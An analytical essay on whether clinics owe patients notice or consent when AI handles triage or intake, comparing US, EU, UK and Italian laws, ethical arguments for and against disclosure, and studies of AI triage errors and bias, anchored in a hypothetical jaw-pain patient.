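Illinois requires consent in behavioural health under its 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which has the title that SB 903 would have had. Before using AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session, a therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and obtain consent. A general terms-of-use agreement does not count as consent, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. The act also forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, even if the client agrees.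 The consent rule therefore protects the privacy of the conversation and the ban protects the client from the software's judgement, but neither covers a patient with jaw pain at an ordinary clinic.

Colorado passed a general AI act in 2024, postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law mainly requires notice when software materially influences important decisions, including decisions about health care. After an adverse outcome, it also provides for an explanation and a chance of human review. These rights could matter more in triage than the notice if a four-day wait counts as an adverse outcome, but a clinic would argue that it offered the patient an appointment and denied her nothing.

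### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires the provider of an AI system, usually the company that developed it, to design the system so that people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with AI. Unlike Texas law, it makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

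The duty falls on the developer, so a clinic that buys a properly labelled chat agent has little to do under this article. A clinic that has an agent built and runs it under its own name may itself be the provider. In either case, the article requires the company to tell the patient only that she is dealing with AI, not whether a nurse will read her answers, so the notice could be identical in variants 1 and 3.

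The EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, alongside software that ranks emergency calls. A hospital that uses such a system to make or support decisions about patients must tell them so. This applies even if patients never interact with the system, as when it only displays a score on a nurse's screen. Hospitals must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and patients can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them.

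These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The duty to inform people covers only the listed uses, not the product category. Triage software can qualify as a medical device, so a product might have to meet the act's demanding safety requirements while its users owe patients no notice under the high-risk rules. Notice may therefore depend on the word "emergency" in the list, which plainly covers an emergency department. Whether it covers a general clinic's website is debatable, although a program that decides that jaw pain can wait four days is also deciding that it is not an emergency.

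### Data protection and automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to requiring consent for AI triage. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. European regulators' guidelines list decisions about access to health services as an example of such decisions.

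For most kinds of data, the GDPR lets an organisation make such fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract or authorised by law. The rules for health data are stricter. A clinic ordinarily needs no consent to use a patient's health data for her care, because the GDPR has a separate ground for that, but this ground does not cover fully automated decisions. For those, the clinic needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects her rights. A clinic running variant 3 without such a law must therefore get her explicit consent. When it collects her answers, it must also tell her that software will make the decision and give her meaningful information about the logic and likely consequences.

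Having a nurse click "approve" may not be enough for a clinic to avoid these requirements. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a German credit agency calculated how likely people were to repay loans, and a lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the other party "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, variant 2 would fall within Article 22 if a nurse almost always accepts the software's urgency level, even though a human formally decides. The case concerned credit, and a hospital could argue that a nurse who has also talked to the patient is different. Still, the ruling gives clinics in Europe a legal reason to check whether their nurses actually review the software's urgency levels.

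Violations of these rules can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. Patients may also claim compensation, including for distress, which most of the American statutes do not offer.

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and later amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the limits on automated decisions that use ordinary data. For health data it kept a requirement close to the European one, which explicit consent is one way to meet. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, and the Information Commissioner's Office has long advised that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. An English practice whose software books nine in ten appointments without staff would struggle to claim such involvement for each booking. It would need to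 rely on consent or on a legal basis in the public interest. In both cases it must tell patients about the decision and let them contest it before a human.

### Italy

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 10, 2025, supplements the EU AI Act with national rules. Article 7 gives patients a right to know about the use of AI in their care. The right doesn't depend on whether they interact with the software, whether the AI is generative, or whether a clinician reviews the result. It is by far the broadest notice rule here, and also the vaguest. The article doesn't specify who must inform the patient, sets no deadline, and contains no penalty of its own. A separate article on the professions requires practitioners to tell clients, in clear, simple and complete language, about the AI they use.

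Article 7 also treats AI as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision to medical professionals. This limits what the clinic may do, and a patient cannot waive the limit by clicking to agree.

| Law and start date | Who must tell, and when the duty arises | Timing and form | Is agreement necessary? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | Health care provider, if AI has a role in care; some read this as only AI the patient interacts with | By the date care begins; plain written language | No | $10,000 to $200,000 per uncured violation, plus daily penalties |
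| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | Practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes | No set time or form | No | Up to $25,000 for deliberate non-disclosure |
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospital, clinic or doctor's office that sends clinical messages from generative AI without a clinician's review | In the message, with a way to reach a human | No | Licensing sanctions |
| Utah's AI act, as amended (May 2025) | Regulated professional, if the client has a high-risk interaction with generative AI | Before a written exchange or at the start of a spoken one | No | Up to $2,500 per violation |
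| Illinois therapy act (August 2025) | Therapist who uses AI with a recorded or transcribed session | Beforehand, in writing | Yes | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | Developer of AI that interacts directly with people | By the first interaction | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk notice (December 2027) | Hospital or clinic that uses a listed system, such as emergency triage | No set form | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
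| Italy's Law 132/2025 (October 2025) | Any AI in care; the article names no one as responsible | No set time or form | No | None in the article |
| GDPR, Article 22 (May 2018) | Organisation responsible for the data, if software alone makes a significant decision | When it collects the data | Explicit consent, unless a public-interest law applies | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |

### The jaw-pain case in Texas, California and Italy

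In variant 1, where a chat agent takes the history and a nurse decides, the patient should receive notice in all three places. The Texas clinic falls under HB 149 on either reading, though it could arguably give the notice after the chat, as long as it did so by the date of the nurse's decision. SB 1188 may also apply if the summary suggests possible diagnoses. In California, if the agent is generative, the disclaimer must stay on the screen while she types, with instructions for reaching a human. The instructions could help her more than the disclaimer, because she could call and describe her tiredness to someone who might recognise its importance. In Italy, Law 132 gives her a right to know that AI is being used, and the agent's developer must also make clear that she is talking to AI.

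The statutes differ most on Variant 2, where the risk score is hidden from the patient. California's AB 3030 doesn't apply, because no AI-generated message reaches her. In Texas the answer depends on how HB 149 is read, and perhaps on whether the score counts as diagnostic under SB 1188. Only Italy clearly entitles her to know. The ghost surgery analogy was also weakest in this variant, so Italy requires notice where the older legal arguments support it least.

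In variant 3, where no human reviews the decision, a Texas clinic must notify her, but the deadline is weak and the clinic may try to wait until her visit four days later. In California she should see the disclaimer during the chat. The clinic might argue that a booking confirmation is administrative, but the questions about her jaw and the advice that she can safely wait concern her health. From January 2027 a regulator could also ask whether AB 1979 permits the arrangement. If the same agent spoke to her by phone as "Anna from the nursing team", it would have to identify itself as AI at the beginning and end of the call. The false introduction could also break a separate California law against AI posing as a licensed professional.

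The notice laws in Texas and California would let the clinic proceed without her agreement. In Italy, the GDPR would require her explicit consent unless a suitable public-interest law covered the system, and the clinic would have to tell her beforehand that no person would make the decision. Even then, Law 132, which leaves medical decisions to professionals, might prohibit the arrangement. The clinic's best defence would be that this rule does not cover triage, because triage is neither diagnosis nor treatment. She could reply that advice to wait is a decision about her care.

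## Arguments for and against a duty to tell patients

Italian law would require the clinic to tell the jaw-pain patient about a hidden risk score, but in California she might never learn of it. Whether the clinic wrongs her by not telling her is a separate question from what the law requires, and the answer shouldn't depend on where she lives.

*Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* (Ellertson and Sharp, 2025) finds no clear consensus among ethicists about when health services need to disclose AI. The people who run those services are still debating the question too. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) reports a September debate among the chief health information officer of Mass General Brigham (a Boston hospital group), the chief executive of the company K Health, and a cardiologist from ARPA-H (a US agency that funds health research).

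The philosopher Joshua Hatherley, who is sceptical of a duty to tell patients, points out in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) that telling them might be wise or generous without being a duty. It is a duty only if a clinician who says nothing does something morally objectionable.

### Four reasons to tell

According to the argument from choice, a patient is entitled to the facts that affect decisions about her care, including who or what judged her case. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Michigan Law Review Note about radiology, defends a right to know who, or what, "exercised authority over their care". That right doesn't include a technical explanation, a veto or a human-only alternative. But if the patient can't refuse the software, knowing about it gives her little choice unless she can go elsewhere. The jaw-pain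 patient can go elsewhere, and she has to decide whether to wait four days. For a patient with no other option, the argument has to rest on respect instead. On that view, clinicians should treat people as able to understand information that affects them, whatever they then do with it.

The argument from deception doesn't depend on there being a decision to make. It holds that a clinic shouldn't leave a patient with a false belief about whom she is talking to when it could foresee the mistake and easily correct it. Frank Ursin and co-authors, quoted by Hatherley, write that non-disclosure "may amount to a form of deceit". In *Cautious optimism*, a study of public views on medical AI, one participant said, "I would want to know that I am talking to a machine". The argument applies to a chat agent that a patient could mistake for a nurse, but not to variant 2, where she correctly believes she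 is speaking to a nurse. It will also weaken if people come to assume that every chat window is automated.

Doctors at UC San Diego Health use generative AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and the health system's AI committee debated whether to tell patients. The arguments against were that doctors already used other documentation shortcuts and that a notice might worry people. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, the committee decided to tell them, and each message now says that a named doctor reviewed and edited the automated text. Three of the health system's staff, including its chief medical information officer, Marlene Millen, defended disclosure as a way to protect trust. In a passage quoted by Patient Safety Learning, they wrote that AI drafts may not sound like the doctor, so patients who have had no warning may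 begin to doubt that the replies are authentic.

The argument from trust depends on a prediction about what happens when patients find out, and a notice could also reduce trust in a tool that deserves it. For drafted messages, at least, *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* found no large drop in satisfaction after disclosure. But the argument alone gives a clinic no reason to mention software that patients will never discover, such as the scoring tool in variant 2.

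The remaining argument is that patients can catch errors. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that a patient who knows AI contributed to her scan is better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report mistakes. This argument is stronger for triage than for scanning, because patients know things about their symptoms that a program may not have asked about, while few can check the reading of their own ultrasound. If the jaw-pain patient knew that software was choosing the questions, she might mention the tiredness it had not asked about, or telephone.

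A patient who is told she is talking to an AI would still need some idea of what could go wrong. She would not learn from "This chat uses AI" that automated questions can miss an unusual heart attack, and if she mistook a heart attack for toothache, she would not know there was an error to report. An invitation to add anything the questions had missed would help her more, as would the instructions for reaching a human that California requires.

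### What a notice is supposed to achieve

In 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes a right to notice and explanation. Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025), in *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, argue that the purpose of this right in health care is unclear. They propose three functions: to notify patients about their care, to educate them and promote trust, and to meet the standards for informed consent.

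Disclosure can serve different purposes, which call for different notices. Telling patients "You are chatting with an automated assistant" is enough to satisfy the argument from deception. To catch errors, patients also need to understand something about how the tool can fail. Informed consent requires still more, including information about risks and alternatives and the freedom to refuse.

Education is the hardest of the three. Hurley, interviewed in *Clinicians Need More Clarity on Ethical Obligations with AI* (Kusterbeck, 2025), asked how deep an explanation should go and whether a detailed one is possible when nobody can interpret the system. Ankolekar (2026) writes in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that technical, clinical and literacy barriers may keep even well-meant explanations from reaching patients in a form they can use.

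Opacity is probably the smaller of these problems. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the reply that informed consent has never required patients to understand how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. A useful explanation of triage software could leave out the mathematics and tell patients how often the software underrates the urgency of symptoms like theirs. Hurley adds that some patients may not want to know. That justifies keeping the explanation optional, but hardly justifies dropping the one-line notice, which they can ignore.

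### Hatherley's case against a duty

Hatherley examines four arguments for disclosure and rejects them all.

One argument for telling patients is that medical AI carries risks: it may fail in new settings, reproduce biases in its training data or be misled by attackers who feed it manipulated data. Hatherley thinks the danger to patients from such attacks is exaggerated, since they are more likely to be used for insurance fraud and simple detectors catch them. Hatherley argues that hospitals should deal with the other risks by testing the tool properly, restricting it or not using it. Telling patients does not make a bad tool safer, and it shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could fix it. Hatherley also sees a double standard, because nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own biases.

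The argument from rights draws on Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Patients can't use that right if nobody tells them about the AI. Ploug and Holm base the right to refuse on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as the concern that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. Hatherley replies that patients have rational concerns about managed care too, but have no right to refuse it. A right to refuse AI would also require hospitals to keep duplicate equipment once AI was a standard part of X-ray and ECG machines.

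Under the argument from materiality, information matters if it would change many patients' decisions. Hatherley borrows Cohen's comparison of AI to the lectures and journal articles that doctors draw on without telling patients, and argues that patients' reactions don't determine what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse a gay doctor, but doctors would have no duty to disclose their sexuality. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it outperforms people, concerns those who use the algorithm. There is no evidence that patients feel the same about a doctor who uses one. Hatherley also regards the aversion as irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't share it.

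The argument from autonomy is that patients should be told because the software reflects values they may not hold. Watson for Oncology, for example, favoured treatments that lengthen life over those that preserve its quality. Hatherley answers that textbooks reflect values too, and that a doctor who knows the software's priorities can still talk through the options with the patient.

Hatherley also claims that a duty to disclose could harm patients. A hospital that installs a poorly tested tool and discloses it can point to the notice when the tool fails, and its clinicians may feel they have done their due diligence. Disclosure then becomes a "buffer" against accountability. Hatherley offers no example of this happening, but it is plausible given how often people accept terms of service without reading them.

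Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, also worry that hospitals will use consent to excuse tools that lack good evidence, since consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. They don't reject disclosure altogether. Once a hospital has established that a tool is safe, effective and fair, they would ask whether the patient has a choice about its use. A patient can decide whether to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but neither she nor her clinician can usually opt out of a sepsis warning that runs in the hospital's records system.

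Their conclusion is better. A clinic can owe a patient both a sound tool and the truth about it, and meeting one obligation doesn't excuse it from the other. Hatherley's warning does affect how the disclosure should be worded. "AI can make mistakes, so seek help if you feel worse" shifts the risk to the patient, whereas "a nurse will read your answers today" commits the clinic to act.

### What remains when software asks the questions

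Hatherley's paper covers only decision-support tools, which inform a clinician's judgement, and only those that stop learning before they go into use. The risk score in variant 2 is such a tool, and the case against a duty to tell patients largely holds for it.

In variant 1 the patient deals with the algorithm herself, so the research on algorithm aversion applies to her. Avoiding the software is not obviously irrational for her. It would be if she knew the software was better than a nurse, but she has no evidence either way, and her symptoms are unusual. The comparison with a journal article is also weaker in this variant.

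Less of the argument applies in variant 3. Hatherley's answer about built-in values assumed a clinician who knows those values and can make allowances for them. In triage software, the cut-off between urgent and routine reflects such a value, because it trades missed heart attacks against unnecessary same-day visits. A cautious patient might want a different cut-off, but in variant 3 she has nobody to discuss it with.

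The objections to a right of refusal were also aimed at its strong version, which covers any use of AI. Ploug and Holm describe a weaker version that covers only diagnosis and planning done entirely by AI, which Hatherley sets aside because decision support always involves a human. Variant 3 involves no human, so the weaker right applies to it if a four-day wait counts as a plan. A clinic that still employs nurses could honour that right without duplicate machines.

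The four arguments Hatherley tests don't include the argument from deception. The omission matters little for a hidden score, but avoiding deception is the main reason to tell patients about an unlabelled chat agent. The point that telling patients about a bad tool doesn't fix it still applies, especially in variant 3, where no clinician is there to catch the tool's mistakes.

### Overload and the choice of suture

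Some people who value honesty still think a duty to disclose would give patients too many notices. Ellertson and Sharp imagine a hospital that uses AI to pick a supplier of hand sanitizer and ask whether every bottle would need a label. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, heard a similar complaint in focus groups with 19 people who work at or with the Texas Medical Center in Houston. Patient advocates and ethicists often favoured telling patients at the point of care. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients and adding to their own paperwork, and one expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI tools. The sample is too small to show how common these views are.

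The objection succeeds against a duty to disclose everything, but few people propose one. Sara Gerke, for instance, favours "proportionate transparency", according to Medical Economics. A one-line notice in a chat window takes none of a clinician's time, and patients in the study of drafted messages preferred the shortest statement they were shown.

Patients seem to draw the line in a similar place. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, some patients wanted to be told about AI that played a critical part in their care but didn't mind not being told about AI used for scheduling. A clinic should be careful about exempting scheduling from disclosure, because the agent in variant 3 sets the urgency level and books the visit in one step.

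A bioinformatician in the Houston groups asked whether a surgeon needs permission to use a type of suture, and what should happen if the patient demands one that the surgeon thinks is wrong. The same participant mentioned an on-call doctor looking something up at night, and wondered whether failing to look it up might be the greater risk. A patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the situation to using a plumber, whom he wouldn't ask about tools. Another patient in that study wanted to know so that he would understand that AI had influenced the physician's opinion.

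The suture example is mostly about permission, since a surgeon can refuse a patient's choice of thread and still tell her what he used. It also compares AI with a tool that doesn't assess the patient, whereas a risk score is in effect an opinion about how ill she is, though the nurse can overrule it. In variant 3, the software corresponds to the surgeon rather than the suture, so the example no longer supports the clinic's position. Mello and colleagues ask whether AI should be treated like the decision aids that doctors seldom mention, and for variant 2 the answer could well be yes.

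Refusal is harder to accommodate. One Houston physician couldn't think of a way to switch some models off and asked whether a patient who objected could still get care. Some participants therefore proposed telling patients about AI without letting them opt out. That would satisfy the argument from deception, but the argument from choice has little force if patients can't opt out.

### Mrs. Jones and the Singapore emergency department

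*A Patient’s Journey with Medical AI*, a teaching tool from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, follows an imaginary patient, Mrs. Jones. She finds a dark spot on her neck, fears skin cancer and texts a photograph to her health care provider's digital service. Within seconds the service asks when she noticed the spot, whether it has changed and whether it is flat or raised. The service replies that it understands this might be worrying, tells her to see her provider immediately and sends a booking link. Mrs. Jones believes she has been texting a clinician, but no clinician took part.

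This is variant 3 with a good result. The advice is cautious, and a nurse would probably have given the same, so Mrs. Jones has no error to catch and no reason to choose differently. If the service wronged her, it was by leaving her with a false belief. Its defenders could say that it never claimed to be human and that a reply within seconds should have made her suspicious. But a health system that lets its software write "I understand this might be worrying" can expect patients to think a person wrote it. One more sentence, saying that the reply came from software, would have prevented the mistake, and the risk of overloading patients with information doesn't justify leaving it out.

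The Hastings Center goes further and says that not telling her undermined her informed consent, including her consent to share health information. That is less certain, since she might have sent the photograph anyway. The Center also asks whether truly informed consent would require comparing AI and human error rates, which would be a lot for a frightened woman to take in on her phone.

In Singapore, Dunn and Liu (2023), in *What you need to know about AI's role in your A&E visit*, considered two ways a doctor might use an AI score in a crowded emergency department. The doctor either decides how soon to see a patient and then consults the score, or is a "mere technician" who follows it. Dunn and Liu think neither doctor has to tell patients upfront. Their main argument is close to Cohen's, extended to doctors who rely entirely on a colleague's view or a research paper. They add that extra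 detail can take time, confuse patients and undermine their trust.

This argument is persuasive about the doctor who uses judgement, but less so about the technician, because a doctor who defers to a colleague at least passes on a clinician's opinion of the case. Dunn and Liu also make their argument conditional on there being no compelling evidence of widespread public worry or misunderstanding about AI. Mukherjee (2026) reports that a US survey has since found that most Americans want providers to disclose AI use. People can want disclosure without being worried about AI, and Singaporeans may feel differently, but the condition now needs checking.

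Dunn and Liu make an exception for a patient who asks why she has to wait so long. The doctor must then explain the AI's part in the decision and be ready to say why it is reliable, because the answer is relevant to whether she stays. It is equally relevant to another patient's choice, even if she hasn't asked because it never occurred to her that software had ranked her. They would reply that doctors should respond to the concerns patients raise instead of telling everyone everything. That can work in a waiting room, where patients see others go in ahead of them and can find a doctor to question. The jaw-pain patient is at home and sees no queue, and in variant 3 she could ask only the program that made the decision.

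## Errors of AI triage and intake in clinical use

Many of the arguments about telling patients depend on how often the software makes mistakes. A jury following *Kokemoor* would want to compare the software's error rate with that of the staff it replaced. A clinic would need the same figure to give the jaw-pain patient an honest warning.

Researchers have seldom measured the errors of AI triage and intake in clinical use. They more often measure the staff time a system saves, ask patients whether they liked it, or test a chatbot on written cases, which describe imaginary patients whose correct urgency level doctors have already set. A scoping review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found ten studies of symptom assessment, which relied mainly on people's own reports of their perceptions and use. Written cases can include as many rare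 emergencies as researchers want, but they give the software a complete, orderly account, so they do not test whether it can get one from a worried patient. Studies with real patients do test this, but most are small and include few emergencies.

### The AMIE study in Boston

The fullest study of AI intake with real patients ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur and colleagues recruited patients who had an urgent appointment for a single complaint. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text chat with the AI system AMIE, which asked about the complaint, repeated back what it had understood so the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary.

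A physician watched every chat live over a video call while the patient shared her screen. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused her serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if she asked to stop. No physician stopped any of the 100 completed chats.

However, Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions on which the physicians spoke up. One physician asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. None of these cases met the criteria for stopping a chat, because a sentence or two from the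 physician was enough. In variant 3, no physician would be there to add when the patient should seek emergency care.

Ninety-eight of the 100 patients went on to see a doctor. Eight weeks later, three internists who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patients' records and settled on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases (90 percent). The match was among the first three possibilities in 75 percent of cases and first in 56 percent.

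In 52 of the cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so the internists relied on a doctor's presumed diagnosis. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list before the visit, which may have made agreement more likely. Eight other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the doctors' without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike the doctors, AMIE had not examined the patients or seen their records.

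A list of seven possible diagnoses can help a doctor prepare for a visit, but a patient at home needs to know whether to come in today. The study could not show whether AMIE would tell her that, because the clinic's triage staff had already decided that none of the participants needed emergency care. The patient with jaw pain reached AMIE only because those staff had not recognised her possible heart attack. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that how AMIE handles emergencies in the real world "remains unstudied".

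The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language was not English, and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. Over half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60, but the participants were younger. The researchers paid them $25 for the chat and doubled the payment when recruitment was slow. Participants signed a consent form and knew that a physician was watching. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but only 114 patients signed the form and began a chat. People who dislike AI or struggle with computers were unlikely to take part.

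The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AMIE did better than a paper questionnaire or a medical assistant. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded it. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the underlying model with a faster one to cut delays, so each version was used with only about 50 patients. The run of 100 chats without a stop is limited evidence of safety, because if 3 percent of such chats were dangerous enough to stop, a study of this size would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

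In Boston, doctors returned 60 questionnaires after the visits, and in 16 of them they reported not having had a chance to read the transcript or the summary. This was partly because research staff had to email the documents, which a better-integrated system would avoid. It did little harm because every patient was about to see the doctor anyway. An unread summary would matter more in variant 1, where the nurse has nothing else to go on.

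### Tools already in routine use

Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute piloted a voice agent that collects intake data from callers. The pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and the institute will now use the agent at all eight of its North Carolina locations. Yesil argues that the agent improves safety because nurses are slower to reach patients with severe side effects when scheduling calls flood the line.

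That is plausible, but calls would have fallen by the same amount whether every diverted caller wanted to move an appointment or a few had a fever after chemotherapy, which can be an emergency. To find out, the institute would need nurses to listen to a sample of the calls that never reached them. The patients who benefit from the shorter queue are also not the ones at risk from an agent's mistake, so a caller could reasonably want to know about both the benefit and the risk.

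The emergency department tool that recommends a triage level to the nurse has been studied on a much larger scale. Taylor and colleagues ran the original before-and-after study, and Levin and colleagues reuse its data on 170,723 visits to three departments. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjustment for other changes, the tool accounted for about 16 of those 19 minutes. The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits. Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher, so independent confirmation would be useful.

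The same counts allow a rough check on the sickest patients. Subtracting the visits that nurses placed at levels 3 to 5 leaves 22,769 at the two most urgent levels before the tool arrived and 22,721 afterwards. Total visits rose by nearly 8,000, so the share at those levels fell from about 27 to 25 percent. The extra visitors may have been less ill, the tool may have helped nurses stop overrating some patients' urgency, or some seriously ill patients may have been placed too low in the queue. Telling these explanations apart requires data on outcomes, such as how many patients at levels 4 and 5 went on to need intensive care, which staffing and revenue data do not provide.

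The results reflect nurses and software working together. The nurses could see their patients and override the software's recommendation, so the results provide little evidence of what the software would do alone.

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,470 adults in Portugal who used Ada Health's symptom checker through the app of CUF, the country's largest private health care network. The checker listed likely conditions and advised how soon to seek care. Participants reported their plans before and after reading the advice, and the researchers used health records and an email survey to find out what they actually did.

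Of the 717 people whose plans and behaviour were both known, only 41 percent ended up with the level of care they had first intended. Visits to primary care rose from 16 to 42 percent, and visits to specialists fell from 50 to 30 percent. Emergency visits also rose, from 13 to 21 percent, so the checker did not simply keep people away from hospital.

For under-triage, the important group is the 96 people who had planned to go to an emergency department. After using the checker, 37 of them chose something less urgent. Senior physicians reviewed 29 of these cases and judged that 27 patients had rightly avoided an emergency visit and two had not. Nobody reviewed the other eight. With so few cases, the true share of sound decisions could be from 78 to 98 percent. The physicians rated the cases without seeing later tests or treatments, although the researchers separately checked for hospital stays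 and return visits to the emergency department.

The researchers also never learned what happened to 749 of the 1,470 participants, about half, because they neither visited a CUF facility within two weeks nor answered the survey. Most were probably fine, but this group would also include anyone an ambulance took to a different hospital, who would be among the least likely to answer an email about symptom checkers.

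The researchers told participants not to use the checker in an emergency, but it advised 186 of them, about one in eight, to seek emergency care or call an ambulance. Some of that advice was surely overcautious, but a warning not to use a tool in an emergency is of limited use to people who don't know whether they are having one. The jaw-pain patient, for example, suspects a bad tooth and would use the tool despite the warning.

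The participants in Cotte and colleagues' study were a small fraction of the 33,746 people the app invited, and the study had no comparison group without the symptom checker. The German research ministry funded the work, and Ada Health describes Cotte as its clinical studies adviser. The design is still better than most for this question because the researchers followed people after the chat ended.

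Brodeur and colleagues cite several other systems that real patients have used. Zeltzer and colleagues looked back at virtual urgent care visits and compared an AI's initial recommendations with the physicians' final ones. Physicians rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot run by Alan Health, within 15 minutes. Hippocratic AI's agents do only low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand patients over to nurses. Because clinicians work so closely with these systems, a low error rate may reflect the clinicians' work. An older symptom checker from Babylon Health, which operated on its own, raised concerns about missed diagnoses. So there is least evidence for variant 3, in which an error is most likely to reach the patient.

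### Real records replayed in experiments

Researchers can also test a model on past patients' records and compare its choices with what happened to those patients. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes one such study, by Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas, published in npj Digital Medicine. They used emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, where only one patient in each pair later got worse. They then asked several language models which patient in each pair should go first.

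When the summaries contained only neutral clinical facts, the models picked the patient who would deteriorate at a rate well above chance. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked again, running 221,556 comparisons across 18 kinds of detail. A label marking the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5 percent. Stigmatising wording caused harmful switches more often than a neutral description of the same fact, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

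These percentages are the worst results among several models, and they measure how often a model changed its choice between two people. They are not the share of patients that software would under-triage in a real waiting room, where a nurse ranks everyone at once and can look at them. According to Alexander, Jarrett concludes that bias varies by model and that hospitals should test each tool against real outcomes before using it.

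Race, language and insurance status produced no consistent harmful shift, but Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, reported bias when they looked at sex and race together. They also found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did. The methods differ enough that both findings on bias could be correct for the models tested.

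For the jaw-pain patient, the result about labels matters if the software reads her record. In variant 2, a note about past panic attacks could push her down the list if a language model that read such notes produced the score. The Texas result may not apply to the tool in Taylor's study, which is a different kind of program. A chat agent that uses only what she types would not have the label. Staff, including nurses, also often take patients with these labels less seriously, and the researchers suggest that the models absorbed the same stigma from clinical language.

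### Under-triage on written cases

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its launch in January 2026. They used 60 written cases in 21 areas of medicine and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends played the symptoms down. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four urgency levels each time. In clear-cut emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the emergency department 52 percent of the time, usually a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours.

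That percentage comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The service under-triaged 28 of 32 versions of the asthma case and five of 32 versions of the ketoacidosis case. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, it made no such error in 128 answers, so the percentage would have been zero if the main test had used stroke and anaphylaxis instead.

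ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with obvious signs but did worse when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma cases, it identified a rising level of carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The tests did not include heart attacks, but a heart attack that presents as jaw ache and tiredness resembles the cases it missed more than a textbook stroke does.

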